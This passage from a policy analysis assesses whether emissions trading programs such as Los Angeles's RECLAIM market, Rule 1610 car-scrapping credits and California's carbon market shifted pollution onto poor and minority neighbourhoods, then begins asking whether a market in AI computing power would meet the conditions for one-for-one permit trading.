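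An EPA evaluation in 2002 found that allocations exceeded actual emissions by roughly 40 to 60 percent in the first two years, and the cap did not start to bind until 1999. Many people thought the district had needed to be this generous to win political support for the program.

Plants could not bank credits, so the early surplus could not raise emissions later, as banked allowances could in the Acid Rain Program. But plants also had no reserve to draw on if demand suddenly rose.

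### The price crisis of 2000 and 2001

In 1994 the district's economists predicted that a credit for a ton of nitrogen oxides would cost about $577 in 1995 and $1,100 by 1999. The price was about $2,000 in January 2000 and had passed $120,000 by March 2001.

The cap had only just begun to bind when California's electricity crisis hit. Power plants in the basin generated much more electricity than usual, emitted more than their credits allowed and had to buy more from other firms. Fowlie and colleagues cite evidence from Jonathan Kolstad and Frank Wolak that some electricity producers deliberately overpaid for credits so that they could charge more for power.

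In May 2001 the district took fourteen power producers out of the market. They had to pay a fee of about $15,000 for each ton they emitted above their allocation and install the best available controls on their existing generating units by the end of 2004. At about an eighth of the peak price, the fee relieved the producers, but it also let them exceed the cap as long as they paid. They rejoined the market in 2007.

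Credit prices fell once the biggest buyers were gone from the market. By 2002 the monthly average was below $2,000 again, and officials worried that this was too low to give plants a reason to install the equipment the region needed. In 2004 the district cut the allocation for 2007–2011 by another 20 percent.

### Two zones instead of 38

RECLAIM was a zonal permit system with a coastal zone and an inland zone. Coastal plants could buy credits only from other coastal plants, while inland plants could buy from either zone. Trading could therefore move emissions from the coastal zone to the inland zone, but not the reverse.

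The wind in the region usually blows from the west, so exhaust from a coastal plant can pass over the coast and then the inland suburbs, while exhaust from an inland plant mostly affects people farther east. Fowlie and colleagues add that pollution problems tended to be more severe along the coast. A trade that moved a pound of emissions inland was therefore less likely to do extra harm than one that moved a pound toward the coast.

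The 38-zone credit rules of 1990 had also taken wind direction into account, but they could block a sale between two coastal towns if the buyer was upwind. RECLAIM allowed any trade within a zone. This gave each plant more possible trading partners, but it could not prevent emissions from building up around one group of coastal plants.

### Comparing RECLAIM plants with similar plants

Emissions at RECLAIM plants fell by 72 percent between the early 1990s and 2005, but emissions at other California facilities also fell, by 62 percent. Technology, the economy and other regulations were clearly responsible for much of the change. Because people ignored this or made different guesses about what the old rules would have achieved, some called RECLAIM a clear success and others a spectacular failure.

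Fowlie and colleagues matched each RECLAIM plant with three plants that stayed under conventional regulation. They chose plants in the same narrowly defined industry with the most similar emissions before the program. All of the plants were in California counties that violated the federal ozone standard. The researchers compared the change in emissions at each RECLAIM plant with the average change at its matches, and adjusted for any remaining difference in their original emissions. For example, if emissions fell from 100 tons to 30 at a RECLAIM plant and from 100 to 50 at its matches, they would credit RECLAIM with a reduction of 20 tons.

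Between 1990–93 and 2004–05, annual emissions at RECLAIM plants fell by an average of about 21 tons more than at the plants they were matched with. This estimate is imprecise, with a range of roughly 6 to 36 tons. The average plant had emitted about 102 tons a year before the program, so the difference is about 20 percent, the figure for which the study is known. A working paper with the same title (Fowlie, Holland and Mansur 2009) had estimated about 24 percent.

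The percentage is relative to what the plants emitted before RECLAIM, not to what they would have emitted under conventional rules. By this estimate, they would have emitted about 51 tons each under those rules. They ended up at about 31 tons each, which is around 40 percent lower.

The result held up in several checks. Dropping the comparison plants in Los Angeles, or those in northern California, made little difference. Small Los Angeles plants that were exempt from RECLAIM also showed no significant difference from similar plants elsewhere in the state, which suggests that factors unrelated to the market had not put Los Angeles plants on a different path.

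Other checks gave weaker support. Without the power plants, the estimate fell to 14 tons. When the researchers also matched plants by the income and race of their neighbors, the estimate was 18 tons but no longer statistically significant. For the years around the price crisis, they found a clear effect in tons only when they left out the power plants.

The method also has limits that no check could remove:

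- It assumes that without RECLAIM, rules in Los Angeles would have tightened about as fast as those elsewhere. Federal deadlines required similar rates of improvement in ozone across the state's polluted regions, which supports the assumption but doesn't prove it.
- Some industries had few plants to match. Refineries produced over a third of the RECLAIM plants' original emissions, but the sample had only ten of them in the program and 18 outside it.
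- Many plants closed or failed to report in some years. About a third of RECLAIM plants and over half of the others had gaps in their records.
- The comparison is between two whole systems of regulation. RECLAIM had a falling cap, free trading and easier rules for modifying plants, and the study cannot separate their effects.

The last limit matters most for the question of location. Chan and colleagues held total emissions equal in their study of the Acid Rain Program, but in Los Angeles total emissions were lower under the market than in the comparison. A neighborhood could therefore have had less pollution under the market even if trading moved pollution toward it, as long as the overall cut was large enough.

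### Who lived near the cuts

Fowlie and colleagues used 1990 census data to test whether RECLAIM's effect on a plant's emissions varied with the income of the people living nearby or with the share who were Black or Hispanic. They found no significant link with either for long-run changes in emissions.

That is weaker than a finding that the cuts were equal. In one version of the test, each additional percentage point of minority residents went with a cut about 0.4 tons smaller, with a margin of error running from a slightly larger cut to one more than 1 ton smaller. If the minority share around one plant was 10 points higher than around another, the data could not rule out a cut 10 tons smaller, half the average effect.

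The study also found that a small number of neighborhoods had higher emissions within two miles than they would have had under conventional rules. The people there were slightly richer and whiter than average, with a mean household income of $52,000 compared with $47,000. Most other affected neighborhoods had lower emissions, so the researchers concluded that RECLAIM had not contributed to hot spots, in the looser sense of the term.

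In the same study, however, the reductions differed greatly by income. Among people living within half a mile of a RECLAIM plant, those with high incomes lived near plants that cut emissions by an average of 57 tons more than their matched plants, compared with 5 tons for those with low incomes.

The two results can both be right because the test for a link gives each plant equal weight, however many people live nearby, while the averages are weighted by population, so a single large plant in a populous area can change them a lot. The largest emitters tended to make the largest cuts, and the most exposed neighborhoods were mostly white, well-off places along the coast. Richer people saw larger cuts in tons partly because they had more pollution nearby to begin with.

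### Following the wind

All of these figures assume that a plant affects the people in a circle around it, but wind and hills make pollution spread unevenly. Suppose a coastal refinery cuts 50 tons and a factory ten miles inland cuts nothing. A count of emissions near each plant would assign the whole benefit to the refinery's neighbors. If the wind carries most of the refinery's exhaust inland, the factory's neighbors may gain more. In hilly areas, a one-mile circle can include both a wealthy hilltop and a poorer valley where the pollution settles.

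In *Who Wins from Emissions Trading?*, Grainger and Ruangmas (2017) therefore kept the matching method but replaced the circles with a model of the wind. They ran the model twice for each day of 1990 to estimate where each plant's emissions went, on a grid of squares about a kilometer wide. They counted the people in each square, giving more weight to squares that received more of the pollution.

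The table shows how much the results depend on whether the wind model or the circles are used to identify the plants affecting a group. Each number is how many more tons per year those plants cut than matched plants outside RECLAIM. The wind model leaves out power plants, while the circles include them, so the difference between the columns is not entirely due to the wind.

| Group | Fowlie and colleagues, half-mile circle | Fowlie and colleagues, two-mile circle | Grainger and Ruangmas, wind model |
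|---|---|---|---|
| White | 39.5 | 26.9 | 13.9 |
| Black | 15.2 | 14.5 | 19.2 |
| Asian | 23.7 | 16.8 | 15.8 |
| Hispanic | 9.8 | 10.9 | 14.4 |
| Low income | 4.9 | 11.2 | 14.6 |
| High income | 57.1 | 33.5 | 14.6 |

In the wind model, the gap between rich and poor disappears, partly because the model spreads each plant's pollution over a large part of the region, so most plants affect a similar mix of people. Black residents gain the most in this model, but the circle estimates for them are too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

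Grainger and Ruangmas nevertheless concluded that poorer areas gained less than other areas with the same racial and ethnic makeup. Each additional percentage point of people in poverty was associated with a cut about 15 tons smaller. Among areas with the same poverty rate, each additional percentage point of Black residents was associated with a cut 4 tons larger, and each additional point of Hispanic residents with a cut 2.5 tons smaller.

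These apparently steep slopes depend on small differences between plants. The share of affected people in poverty was between 7 and 16 percent for every plant, and for most plants it was within two percentage points of the average. The poverty result is only just significant at the 5 percent level, and the Hispanic result's significance depends on how one calculates the margin of error.

The results also depend on whether the power plants are included. When Grainger and Ruangmas included them, they found no significant link between the cuts and any group. The 13 power plants in their data reduced emissions by an average of 490 tons each, compared with 44 tons at the other 199 plants, so the power plants account for about two fifths of the total fall. Excluding them makes for a better test of trading, because from 2001 they were under a direct order to install controls. But people downwind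 breathed their emissions too, so including them gives a better picture of what happened to the air.

When Grainger and Ruangmas repeated their test with one-mile circles instead of the wind model, again without power plants, the cuts were still smaller where more Hispanic people lived. The links with poverty and with Black residents were no longer significant. Fowlie and colleagues may have missed the Hispanic result because they included power plants and treated Black and Hispanic residents as a single group.

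### What nitrogen oxides leave out

Nobody knows exactly how far from a plant to track its pollution. The wind model predicts substantial amounts of nitrogen oxides 50 miles away. *Testing the assumptions behind emissions trading in non-market goods* (Lejano and Hirose, 2005) uses another model, in which nitrogen oxides taper off within 3 miles. The circles are too small if the wind model is right, but may be reasonable if the other is.

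Neither approach accounts for the chemistry. Much of the harm from nitrogen oxides comes from ozone and fine particles, which form later and often somewhere else. In some conditions, extra nitrogen oxides lower the ozone level. So a map of where the original gas goes may be a poor guide to who gets sick.

Lejano and Hirose found some evidence that plants trading nitrogen oxides were in effect also trading other pollutants, such as volatile organic compounds. This would break condition 3, that nothing else harmful moves with the capped unit. A plant that bought credits and increased production could release more of these compounds over its neighbors, and monitoring nitrogen oxides alone would not detect the increase. Lejano and Hirose also warned that the market had few active traders.

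### Gains for every group, but a change in order

Studying plants one at a time can hide a problem where their pollution overlaps. Suppose two large plants emit 100 tons each and a small one emits 10. A rich neighborhood lies next to each large plant, and a poor neighborhood lies next to the small one but within range of all three. A plant-by-plant study would link higher emissions with richer neighbors, even though the poor neighborhood is exposed to 210 tons and each rich one to 100.

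Mansur and Sheriff (2019), in *Do Pollution Markets Harm Low Income and Minority Communities?*, avoided this by starting with where people live. For each census neighborhood, they added up the emissions from every RECLAIM plant within three kilometers. They did this for emissions in the early 1990s, emissions in 2004–05 under RECLAIM, and estimated emissions in 2004–05 if conventional rules had applied instead.

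They then asked which of the three situations a person would choose before knowing which home in her group she would get. They ranked the members of each group from most to least exposed and added up their exposure person by person. If one situation has a lower running total at every point, then anyone who dislikes pollution, and especially dislikes the risk of very high exposure, should prefer it. This method takes account of the worst-off people as well as the average.

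By this test, RECLAIM was better than conventional rules for every racial and income group, and conventional rules were better than conditions in the early 1990s. Emissions near the most exposed neighborhoods fell from about 4,000 tons a year to just over 1,000. The policies ranked the same when Mansur and Sheriff shifted the circles to allow for the west wind, and when they used Grainger and Ruangmas's wind model. In a later draft, *On the measurement of environmental inequality*, Mansur and Sheriff again found that trading had benefited all groups.

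The order of the groups changed, however. In the early 1990s white residents had the worst distribution of exposure and Black residents the best. Under RECLAIM Black residents still had the best, but white residents now had a better distribution than Hispanic residents. People with incomes above twice the poverty line went from the worst distribution of any income group to the best.

Whether this is unfair depends on the comparison. A poor family near a RECLAIM plant was probably better off than it would have been under the old rules, but richer families gained more and ended up with less pollution from these plants than poorer ones. Mansur and Sheriff also found, when they used the 2000 census instead of the 1990 one, that population shifts might have undermined the gains expected for Black residents.

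Mansur and Sheriff also tried to separate the effect of where emissions occurred from the effect of the lower total. After adjusting for the difference in average exposure, they still found that pollution was more evenly spread across the whole population under RECLAIM. This is the most direct evidence that the larger cut in emissions did not mask a worse distribution of pollution.

Mansur and Sheriff write that they excluded the power plants, but their total of 21,688 tons for the early 1990s equals the emissions of the 13 power plants plus those of Grainger and Ruangmas's 199 other plants. The power plants therefore seem to be in their data. If so, some of the improvement came from the order to install controls, and the evidence about trading is weaker than it looks.

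Together, the studies count against the claim that RECLAIM made poor or minority neighborhoods dirtier on average. They don't settle whether Hispanic residents gained less than white residents. The circles and the order of the groups suggest that they did, but the averages from the wind model show almost no difference.

### The return to plant-by-plant rules

After the cuts of 2004, critics still feared that cheap credits would discourage plants from installing controls. They objected that plants could keep buying credits even when effective controls were available. In March 2017 the district's board decided to phase out the market for nitrogen oxides and return to direct limits on equipment. Later that year California passed Assembly Bill 617, which required air districts in polluted areas to make industrial plants in the state's carbon market install the best available retrofit controls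 by the end of 2023.

The nitrogen market was still running when the deadline passed, because the district first had to write new rules for many kinds of equipment and settle how new and expanded plants would obtain offsets.

The decision is consistent with the finding that RECLAIM plants cut more than similar plants elsewhere. That comparison covers average emissions and ends in 2005, while the later complaint was about particular plants that could have installed better controls and hadn't. A market can reduce average emissions more than conventional rules would and still let some plants delay their own cuts for years.

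## Environmental-justice objections to emissions trading

Long before Los Angeles voted to phase out its nitrogen market, people living beside industrial plants complained that permits let those plants delay cutting their own emissions. In the United States, this complaint came mainly from the environmental-justice movement, which holds that poor people and racial minorities bear more than their share of pollution and have too little say over it. The movement and emissions trading developed over the same decades, and the historical study *Win, Lose, or Draw?* describes how they came into conflict over the way to clean the air.

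Razon (1999), in *What is Good for the Market, Can be Bad for the Health*, writes that the environmental-justice movement gained national attention in 1982, when residents of Warren County, North Carolina, protested against a landfill for toxic oil in a poor, mostly Black area. A year later, federal investigators found that three of the four communities with hazardous-waste landfills in eight southeastern states were majority Black. In 1991, activists at a summit in Washington adopted seventeen principles, including rights to clean air and to take part in environmental decisions "as equal partners".

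### Four separate objections

Critics of trading often make several objections at once, but evidence against one may not affect the others. They can be set out as four arguments:

- **Relocation.** Plants where cuts are expensive buy permits and emit more than their own allocation allows. These plants tend to be in poor and minority neighborhoods. Trading therefore moves pollution toward those neighborhoods.
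- **Buying out.** Poor and minority neighborhoods already have more than their share of old, dirty plants. Conventional rules would make each plant clean up, but trading lets it buy permits instead. Trading therefore leaves an existing inequality in place.
- **Co-pollutants.** Plants release other harmful substances along with the capped one, and permits don't count them. A trade that looks harmless can therefore expose the buyer's neighbors to more of these substances.
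- **Participation.** People are entitled to a say in decisions that expose them to pollution. A plant can buy permits without consulting its neighbors. Trading therefore takes away their say, whatever happens to emissions.

To test whether trading relocates emissions, researchers can compare a plant's emissions with its original allocation. To test whether trading lets plants buy their way out of installing controls, they have to compare the market with a rule that would have made every plant install them. If the government bases allocations on past emissions, a dirty plant in a poor neighborhood may start with more permits than a clean plant in a rich one, and this inequality can then persist even if no plant trades.

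### Scrapped cars and marine terminals

These objections became widely known through a case involving oil terminals in San Pedro and Wilmington, beside the port of Los Angeles. In *Pollution Trading and Environmental Injustice*, Drury, Belliveau and colleagues (1999) called the city's trading policy a failed experiment. Drury was legal director of Communities for a Better Environment, the group that challenged the policy, so theirs is a participant's account. Razon also took many of her facts from the group's complaint and a memo by Drury.

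When a tanker takes on gasoline or crude oil, the rising liquid pushes vapor out of the tank. The vapor contains volatile organic compounds, including benzene, which causes cancer. In 1991 the Los Angeles air district adopted Rule 1142, which required equipment to capture the vapor. Ships had to cut these emissions by 95 percent or keep them below 2 pounds per 1,000 barrels loaded.

In 1993 the district adopted Rule 1610, which also let companies buy old cars from the public and have them destroyed in exchange for credits, which the district based on the pollution the cars would have emitted. The cars had to be pre-1981 models that had been registered in California for two years and could run for at least three more. The rule was separate from RECLAIM, although plants could use the credits there too. The district let five oil companies use car credits instead of installing the vapor equipment.

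Suppose a terminal emits 100 tons of vapor a year and could cut this to 5 tons by installing control equipment. Its owner instead scraps enough cars to remove 95 tons, spread evenly over 100 neighborhoods. Each neighborhood, including the terminal's, gets 0.95 tons less car pollution. The total cut is 95 tons either way, but with the equipment, all of it would have been in the terminal's neighborhood.

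If every ton did the same harm and the neighborhoods had equal populations, total harm would also be the same. A regulator looking only at that total would see no reason to object, even though the people beside the terminal had lost nearly all the improvement that Rule 1142 was meant to bring them. According to the Center for Progressive Reform's *Cap and Evade*, four marine terminals in neighborhoods with 65 percent minority populations bought a large share of the credits.

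The tons were not equally harmful, however. Razon contrasts benzene from ships with carbon monoxide from cars. This overstates the difference, because cars also emit volatile organic compounds, and reducing them was one of the purposes listed in AVAQMD's *Rule 1610. Old-Vehicle Scrapping* (1993), the neighboring Antelope Valley district's copy of the rule. But volatile organic compounds include both benzene and many less toxic chemicals. Treating them as interchangeable makes some sense for smog, which forms across a whole region, but not for the cancer risk near a terminal.

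Some of the credits probably did not represent real cuts in emissions. Razon reports that many of the cars could barely reach the scrapyard, that owners might have given them up anyway, and that an inspector found an engine from one scrapped car resold for use in another. Rule 1610 did not cap emissions from cars, so a credit for a car that would soon have stopped running let total pollution rise.

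It isn't clear how much the companies saved. Razon puts the saving at about 600,000 dollars, the difference between 5 million for the equipment and 4.4 million for the credits. But she also says the equipment would have cost 5 million per company, while the 4.4 million covered all the companies' credits. If so, the five companies together saved about 20 million dollars.

In April 1997 the district's staff proposed wording to make clear that companies could not use car credits to meet federal standards for toxic air pollutants. South Coast AQMD's *Amend Rule 1610* (1997) described this as the rule's existing intent. That July, Communities for a Better Environment asked the EPA to stop the program or withdraw the district's federal funding. The complaint relied on Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bars discrimination in programs that receive federal money. Under the EPA's regulations,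 the group had to show that the program had a discriminatory effect, but not that the discrimination was intentional. According to Razon, the complaint was the first to use Title VI to challenge the distributional effects of emissions trading.

The EPA was still investigating in early 1999. It had already refused to approve Rule 1610 because it doubted that the program cleaned the air, but it said it would not cite environmental justice as a reason until it had revised its general policy on trading. California's air board had gone further in 1998, when its executive officer suspended approval of trading rules and cited Rule 1610's implications for environmental justice.

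The case strongly supports the objections about buying out and co-pollutants. It is weaker evidence of relocation, because the terminals were already polluting the area and the credits mainly let them continue. It also provides little evidence about markets with a fixed cap and a less toxic pollutant.

### Which way the permits flow

A plant buys permits when cutting its own emissions would cost more, regardless of who lives nearby, so nothing in a permit market specifically directs pollution toward poor people. Hernandez-Cortes and Meng (2020), in *Do Environmental Markets Cause Environmental Injustice?*, explain that trading widens the gap in exposure if disadvantaged communities are downwind of the plants with expensive cuts, and narrows it if other communities are. The relocation objection therefore depends on where those plants are, which can differ from one market to another.

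Ringquist (2011), in *Trading Equity for Efficiency in Environmental Protection?*, tested the relocation objection on the Acid Rain Program. He found that allowance trading had not concentrated sulfur dioxide in Black or Hispanic communities, but he found some evidence that it had moved pollution toward communities where many adults had little education. These results count against the objection as a claim about race but leave some support for it as a claim about class.

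Even the reassuring part of this result has limits. Sulfur pollution can travel hundreds of miles, so people who live near a power plant may not be the ones who breathe most of its emissions. Hernandez-Cortes and Meng also list Ringquist's study among those that have trouble separating a policy's effects from patterns that existed before it.

Tracking allowances also can't settle the objection that plants can buy their way out of cutting emissions, because it takes the original allocation as given. In the Acid Rain Program, older coal-fired units bought large numbers of allowances, as the objection predicts. Whether this left minority communities worse off depends on how they would have fared under a rule for individual plants.

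Deschenes and Weber (2025), in *Benefits, Costs, and Distributional Outcomes in an Environmental Market*, made this kind of comparison for the NOx Budget Program, a market in nitrogen oxides in the eastern United States. The program ran from 2003 to 2008 and applied only from May to September, when these gases contribute most to ozone. They estimated what each power-plant unit would have emitted without the market, using factors such as the weather and demand for electricity. They took the difference between this estimate and the unit's actual emissions as its response to the market, and used these responses to work out what further cuts would cost at each unit.

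Deschenes and Weber then simulated a rule that required every coal-fired unit to cut its emissions by the same percentage and achieved the same total cut as the market. The market's cuts cost $413 million, and the uniform cuts would have cost about six times as much. Yet the benefits for air quality were similar, both overall and for each demographic group. Deschenes and Weber explain that this was because the cost of a plant's cuts was not systematically related to the harm its pollution did, either to everyone or to a particular group.

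This is good evidence against both relocation and buying out in that market, at least for large groups of people, but it is weaker for particular places. Most units cut emissions, but some increased them, and the estimated changes at coal units ranged from a fall of 1,038 tons a month to a rise of 165. An average for all Black or Hispanic residents could therefore hide what happened in a town beside a unit that increased its emissions. The comparison of harm also covers only fine particles, although the market's main target was ozone, and the paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

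Research on other markets doesn't show a consistent pattern. In Los Angeles, RECLAIM appears to have benefited every group on average, though perhaps not equally. Deschenes and Weber report that Shapiro and Walker (2021) followed purchases in twelve markets for pollution offsets and found no meaningful increase or decrease in racial or income disparities. Deschenes and Weber also discuss Greenstone and colleagues (2025), who used firms' bids for permits to estimate the cost of cutting emissions at each plant but treated the benefits as going to the region's whole population. Their results therefore can't show whether some neighborhoods gained less than others.

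### Carbon permits and local air in California

Carbon dioxide mixes uniformly, but the plants that emit it often emit local pollutants too. *The Hidden Disequities of Carbon Trading* warns that trading carbon may also mean trading air toxics such as benzene. The Nation's *Will California's Cap and Trade Be Fair?* reports that campaigners in Wilmington, where the earlier fight over Rule 1610 took place, feared that carbon trading would let industry pay to avoid running cleaner operations.

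California's carbon market opened in 2013 and covers power plants, refineries and factories that emit at least 25,000 metric tons of carbon dioxide or its equivalent a year. Objections from environmental-justice groups briefly halted its development in 2011 and nearly stopped its renewal in 2017.

*Carbon trading, co-pollutants, and environmental equity* (2018), by Cushing, Blaustein-Rejto and colleagues, compared emissions before and after trading began, from 2011 to 2015, and found no improvement in how fairly co-pollutants were distributed. According to the Greenlining Institute's *The Biggest Fight Over Cap and Trade Isn’t About What You Think*, some activists called the study the "I told you so report" because pollution had risen in poor and non-white neighborhoods near smokestacks. But the article also reports that, according to lead author Lara Cushing, the study did not show that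 trading had caused the increase. The economy was growing, and gas-fired power plants had to run more after the San Onofre nuclear plant closed.

Hernandez-Cortes and Meng tried to separate the market's effect from these other changes. They compared facilities covered by the market with smaller ones that reported their pollution but were exempt, and checked whether the difference between the two groups' trends changed after 2013. Suppose a refinery's emissions rise from 100 tons to 104 after trading begins, while emissions at comparable exempt plants rise from 100 to 112. A before-and-after comparison shows a rise of 4 tons. The comparison with exempt plants implies that the market lowered the refinery's emissions by 8 tons relative to what they would otherwise have been.

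The published version, *Do environmental markets cause environmental injustice?* (2023), examines industrial facilities regulated only by the carbon market. It estimates that from 2012 to 2017 the program lowered these facilities' emissions of greenhouse gases, nitrogen oxides and two sizes of particles by 3 to 9 percent a year. The gap between disadvantaged and other communities in exposure to local pollution from these facilities narrowed by 6 to 10 percent a year.

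Hernandez-Cortes and Meng also measured exposure differently from most earlier studies. In their 2020 draft, they used a weather model to track pollution from each facility for 24 hours, with four start times every day of the year. They counted a zip code as disadvantaged if any part of it was in the most burdened quarter of the state under California's official score. When they assumed instead that pollution stayed in the facility's own zip code or within a circle around it, the estimated effect was smaller and much less precise.

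The two studies can both be right, because Cushing and colleagues recorded how emissions near people's homes changed, while Hernandez-Cortes and Meng estimated how much of the change in exposure was due to the market. Someone whose air has become dirtier may not care that it would be even dirtier without carbon trading, but a legislator deciding whether to keep the market needs to know that.

The later study is better evidence about cause, but its method could miss some of the relocation that critics fear. In the draft, Hernandez-Cortes and Meng estimated one average percentage effect and applied it to every covered facility. If disadvantaged communities are exposed to 100 units of pollution and others to 60, a 12 percent cut at every facility lowers exposure to 88 and 52.8 and narrows the gap from 40 to about 35. But if facilities affecting disadvantaged communities cut by 4 percent and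 the others by 20 percent, exposure falls to 96 and 48, and the gap widens to 48. With equal numbers of facilities in each group, the average cut would still be 12 percent, so applying that average everywhere would show a narrower gap. Deschenes and Weber note that the 2023 version doesn't estimate separate cuts for each source either.

Another limitation is that the exempt facilities had no carbon limit, so the study compares the market with having no such policy for these plants, not with a rule requiring each refinery to cut its own emissions. It is evidence that the market did not widen the overall gap, but critics can still argue that direct limits would have narrowed it further.

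The results support the premise of the co-pollutant objection, because local pollution fell along with greenhouse gases. Emissions of different pollutants are less closely linked when a plant can filter out only the capped one. Deschenes and Weber found that the nitrogen market did not change emissions of sulfur dioxide or carbon dioxide.

Industrial co-pollutants may also be a small part of what people breathe. *The Collective Origins of Toxic Air Pollution* (Adelman 2013) attributed most toxic hot spots to vehicles. The Center for Progressive Reform, summarizing Adelman's work, notes that industry accounts for about 10 percent of the cancer risk from toxic air pollution in many industrialized parts of Los Angeles. Cutting industry's toxic emissions by a fifth would therefore reduce that risk by at most about 2 percent. But the 10 percent figure is for whole census tracts, and industry's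 share could be much higher for a family living beside a refinery.

### Who gets to decide

None of these estimates can settle the participation objection, which is about whether residents had a say. Trading could halve the pollution around a terminal and make the people living there healthier without giving them a chance to comment on the permits its owner bought. A town could also vote to accept more pollution in return for jobs. Its residents might suffer more harm, but the objection wouldn't apply, at least to those who had a vote.

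A report quoted in Colorlines' *How Pollution Trading Harms Black and Latinx Communities* says that companies trade "with little or no public input" and that trading leaves almost no room for legal or political challenges. Razon similarly criticizes Rule 1610, saying the Los Angeles district had consulted mainly businesses. A resident could object to a new factory at a permit hearing, but there might be no hearing when an existing plant bought credits.

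Under emissions trading, the public can still try to influence legislators and regulators, who set the cap, decide who is covered and choose whether to add local limits. But a statewide hearing on the cap gives the residents of one neighborhood little control over the plant next door. The objection is that residents lose influence over how the general policy affects their own exposure to pollution.

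Conventional regulation did not necessarily give these communities much influence, though. North Carolina built the landfill in Warren County despite the protests. Razon also cites a *National Law Journal* investigation of hazardous-waste sites that found average penalties of $335,566 in white communities and $55,318 in minority ones. Given that record, a market with public data and a strict cap might reduce poor neighborhoods' influence less than critics who raise the participation objection assume.

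Regulators could also require public notice and a hearing before a plant uses a large number of purchased permits. That would give residents back some influence, but it would make trading slower and more expensive, as case-by-case air-quality reviews did in the early American offset programs. How much delay is acceptable depends partly on whether participation is valuable in itself or only because it leads to cleaner air.

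### Cap first, then deal with exposure

Economists usually reply that a carbon market should cut carbon as cheaply as possible, and other policies should protect people from local pollution. Trading makes each ton cheaper to remove, so the government can afford a tighter cap. It can then set local limits on the pollutants that make people sick, instead of requiring every carbon trade to be fair. *Climate Cap and Trade and Pollution Hot Spots* presents the economic case for carbon pricing, which lets firms use their own knowledge to find the cheapest cuts.

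In the nitrogen market, cutting every coal unit equally would have cost roughly 2 billion dollars more than trading, without much difference in who benefited. Legal Planet's *Is Cap and Trade Unfair* (2011) says that more expensive regulation would also raise poor households' electricity bills, and that a carbon market may make it easier to fund programs to help them. The post calls the environmental-justice concerns "fairly speculative" but says they can't just be dismissed. It endorses the approach that a California judge had upheld, in which the state modelled possible hot spots in advance and then monitored for them.

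Companies keep the money that emissions trading saves unless the government makes them share it. *Emissions Trading and Social Justice* argues that free allowances overcompensate industry and in effect give it ownership of the atmosphere at the public's expense. If the government auctions permits instead, it can spend the proceeds on the people who bear the pollution. A 2012 California law directs part of the state's auction revenue to disadvantaged communities.

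Environmental-justice groups have two main answers. One is that money is no substitute for clean air. Food & Water Watch's *Paying to Pollute* (2017) describes promises of funding as a way to entice poor communities to support pollution trading. A grant for solar panels or bus passes might help a family near a refinery, but the refinery could keep emitting as much as before.

Critics also respond that the separate protections are often missing. The Center for Progressive Reform argues that federal controls on toxic air pollutants are too few and poorly enforced. New Source Review, the federal permit process for new and modified plants, doesn't apply if a plant increases its emissions only by running longer hours. A refinery that buys carbon permits to increase production could therefore emit more local pollution without a new review.

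Kaswan (2011) objects to separating the goals. She argues that climate policy will affect energy, transport, housing and land use, so governments should consider its social effects when they design it. She was responding to a critic who feared that using climate policy "to satisfy other agendas" would distract from the problem and create inefficiency.

The economists' approach is more convincing when local protections start at the same time as the market. In California, the law on retrofit controls passed in 2017, four years after carbon trading began, and its deadline was the end of 2023. In the decade between the start of trading and that deadline, people near plants in the carbon market had to rely on whatever local benefits the market happened to bring.

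### Mercury and the case against trading at all

Some critics think the most dangerous pollutants should never be traded, however good the separate protections are. The main test of this view in the United States was the EPA's Clean Air Mercury Rule of 2005, which would have let coal-fired power plants in participating states trade mercury permits one for one. The rule set a national cap of 38 tons a year from 2010 and 15 tons from 2018, compared with emissions of about 48 tons a year before the rule.

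Some mercury from a smokestack drifts around the world, but some falls nearby. Bacteria in lakes and wetlands turn it into methylmercury, which builds up in fish and can damage the developing brains of children whose mothers eat them. Adelman mentions the concern that mercury emissions would concentrate around power plants. The EPA expected the largest plants to make the largest cuts. Supporters of sulfur trading had made a similar prediction about sulfur before 1995.

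The Clean Air Act normally requires each major source of a hazardous pollutant such as mercury to meet a strict standard based on the best-performing plants. To make room for trading, the EPA removed power plants from the list of sources covered by that requirement. The act allowed this only if the EPA found that no plant in the category emitted more than a level that protected public health with an ample margin of safety. A low national total was therefore not enough if even one plant exceeded that level.

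The EPA had not made that finding, and in February 2008 a federal appeals court struck down the rule in *New Jersey v. EPA*. The court ruled on how the agency had taken power plants off the list, and did not decide whether trading would have created hot spots. In 2011 the EPA set mercury limits for individual plants instead. Because trading never began, there is no record of where the mercury would have been emitted.

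Toxicity alone is not a good reason to ban trading. Lead is toxic, but refineries could trade lead rights safely because their gasoline mixed before drivers burned it. Mercury comes out of the smokestack of the plant that holds the permit, so a permit purchase can directly affect the people who fish nearby. The Center for Progressive Reform objects more narrowly to trading toxic substances without effective limits on local concentrations. The EPA could have added such limits to the mercury market, but limits strict enough to protect people eating fish from the nearest lake might have left many plants with little to trade.

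## Whether compute meets the conditions for one-for-one trading

Trading mercury permits is risky because some of the mercury falls near the plant that buys the permit. A market in computing power would not have that problem, since a dangerous AI model can do harm far from the data center where a developer trained it. But for other reasons, computing power is a poor fit for the three conditions for one-for-one trading. The same amount can produce a weather forecast or a model that helps someone build a weapon. Pooling it in one training run may make it more dangerous. And it does harm only through what people make with it. How much this matters depends on whether the danger comes from a few very large training runs, and researchers disagree about that.

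### Training runs and inference

AI researchers call computing power "compute". They measure the amount used in floating-point operations (FLOP) and a chip's speed in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) compares the amount of compute to the distance a car has traveled, and the chip's speed to the car's speed. If 10,000 chips each perform 400 trillion operations a second, they take about 29 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP.

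In a training run, the developer puts data through a model and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions improve. Most of the compute has traditionally gone into pre-training on a huge, general dataset. Developers then improve the model with methods that use less compute, such as fine-tuning it on examples of a particular task.

Running the finished model, which is called inference, takes very little compute each time. According to an estimate that Pistillo and colleagues cite, OpenAI's language model GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train and 3 × 10¹¹ for each inference, so training used as much compute as a trillion inferences. But a popular model may have hundreds of millions of users, so inference can use far more compute over the model's lifetime than training did. A cap on all compute would therefore cover a great deal of everyday use as well as training.

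### The same FLOP in different uses

Suppose a weather service, an online shop and an AI developer each use 10²⁵ FLOP. The weather service simulates storms, the shop runs an already trained language model to answer customers' questions, and the developer trains a frontier model, one at the leading edge of what AI can do. Under one-for-one trading, all three need the same number of permits.

But they don't create the same risk. The storm simulation can't help anyone attack a power grid. Answering questions about late parcels is nearly as safe, though the shop's model might do harm if someone else ran it for another purpose. The training run leaves behind weights that people can copy, modify and run for years. If the weather service sells its permits to the developer, total compute stays the same but the risk goes up, so condition 1 fails.

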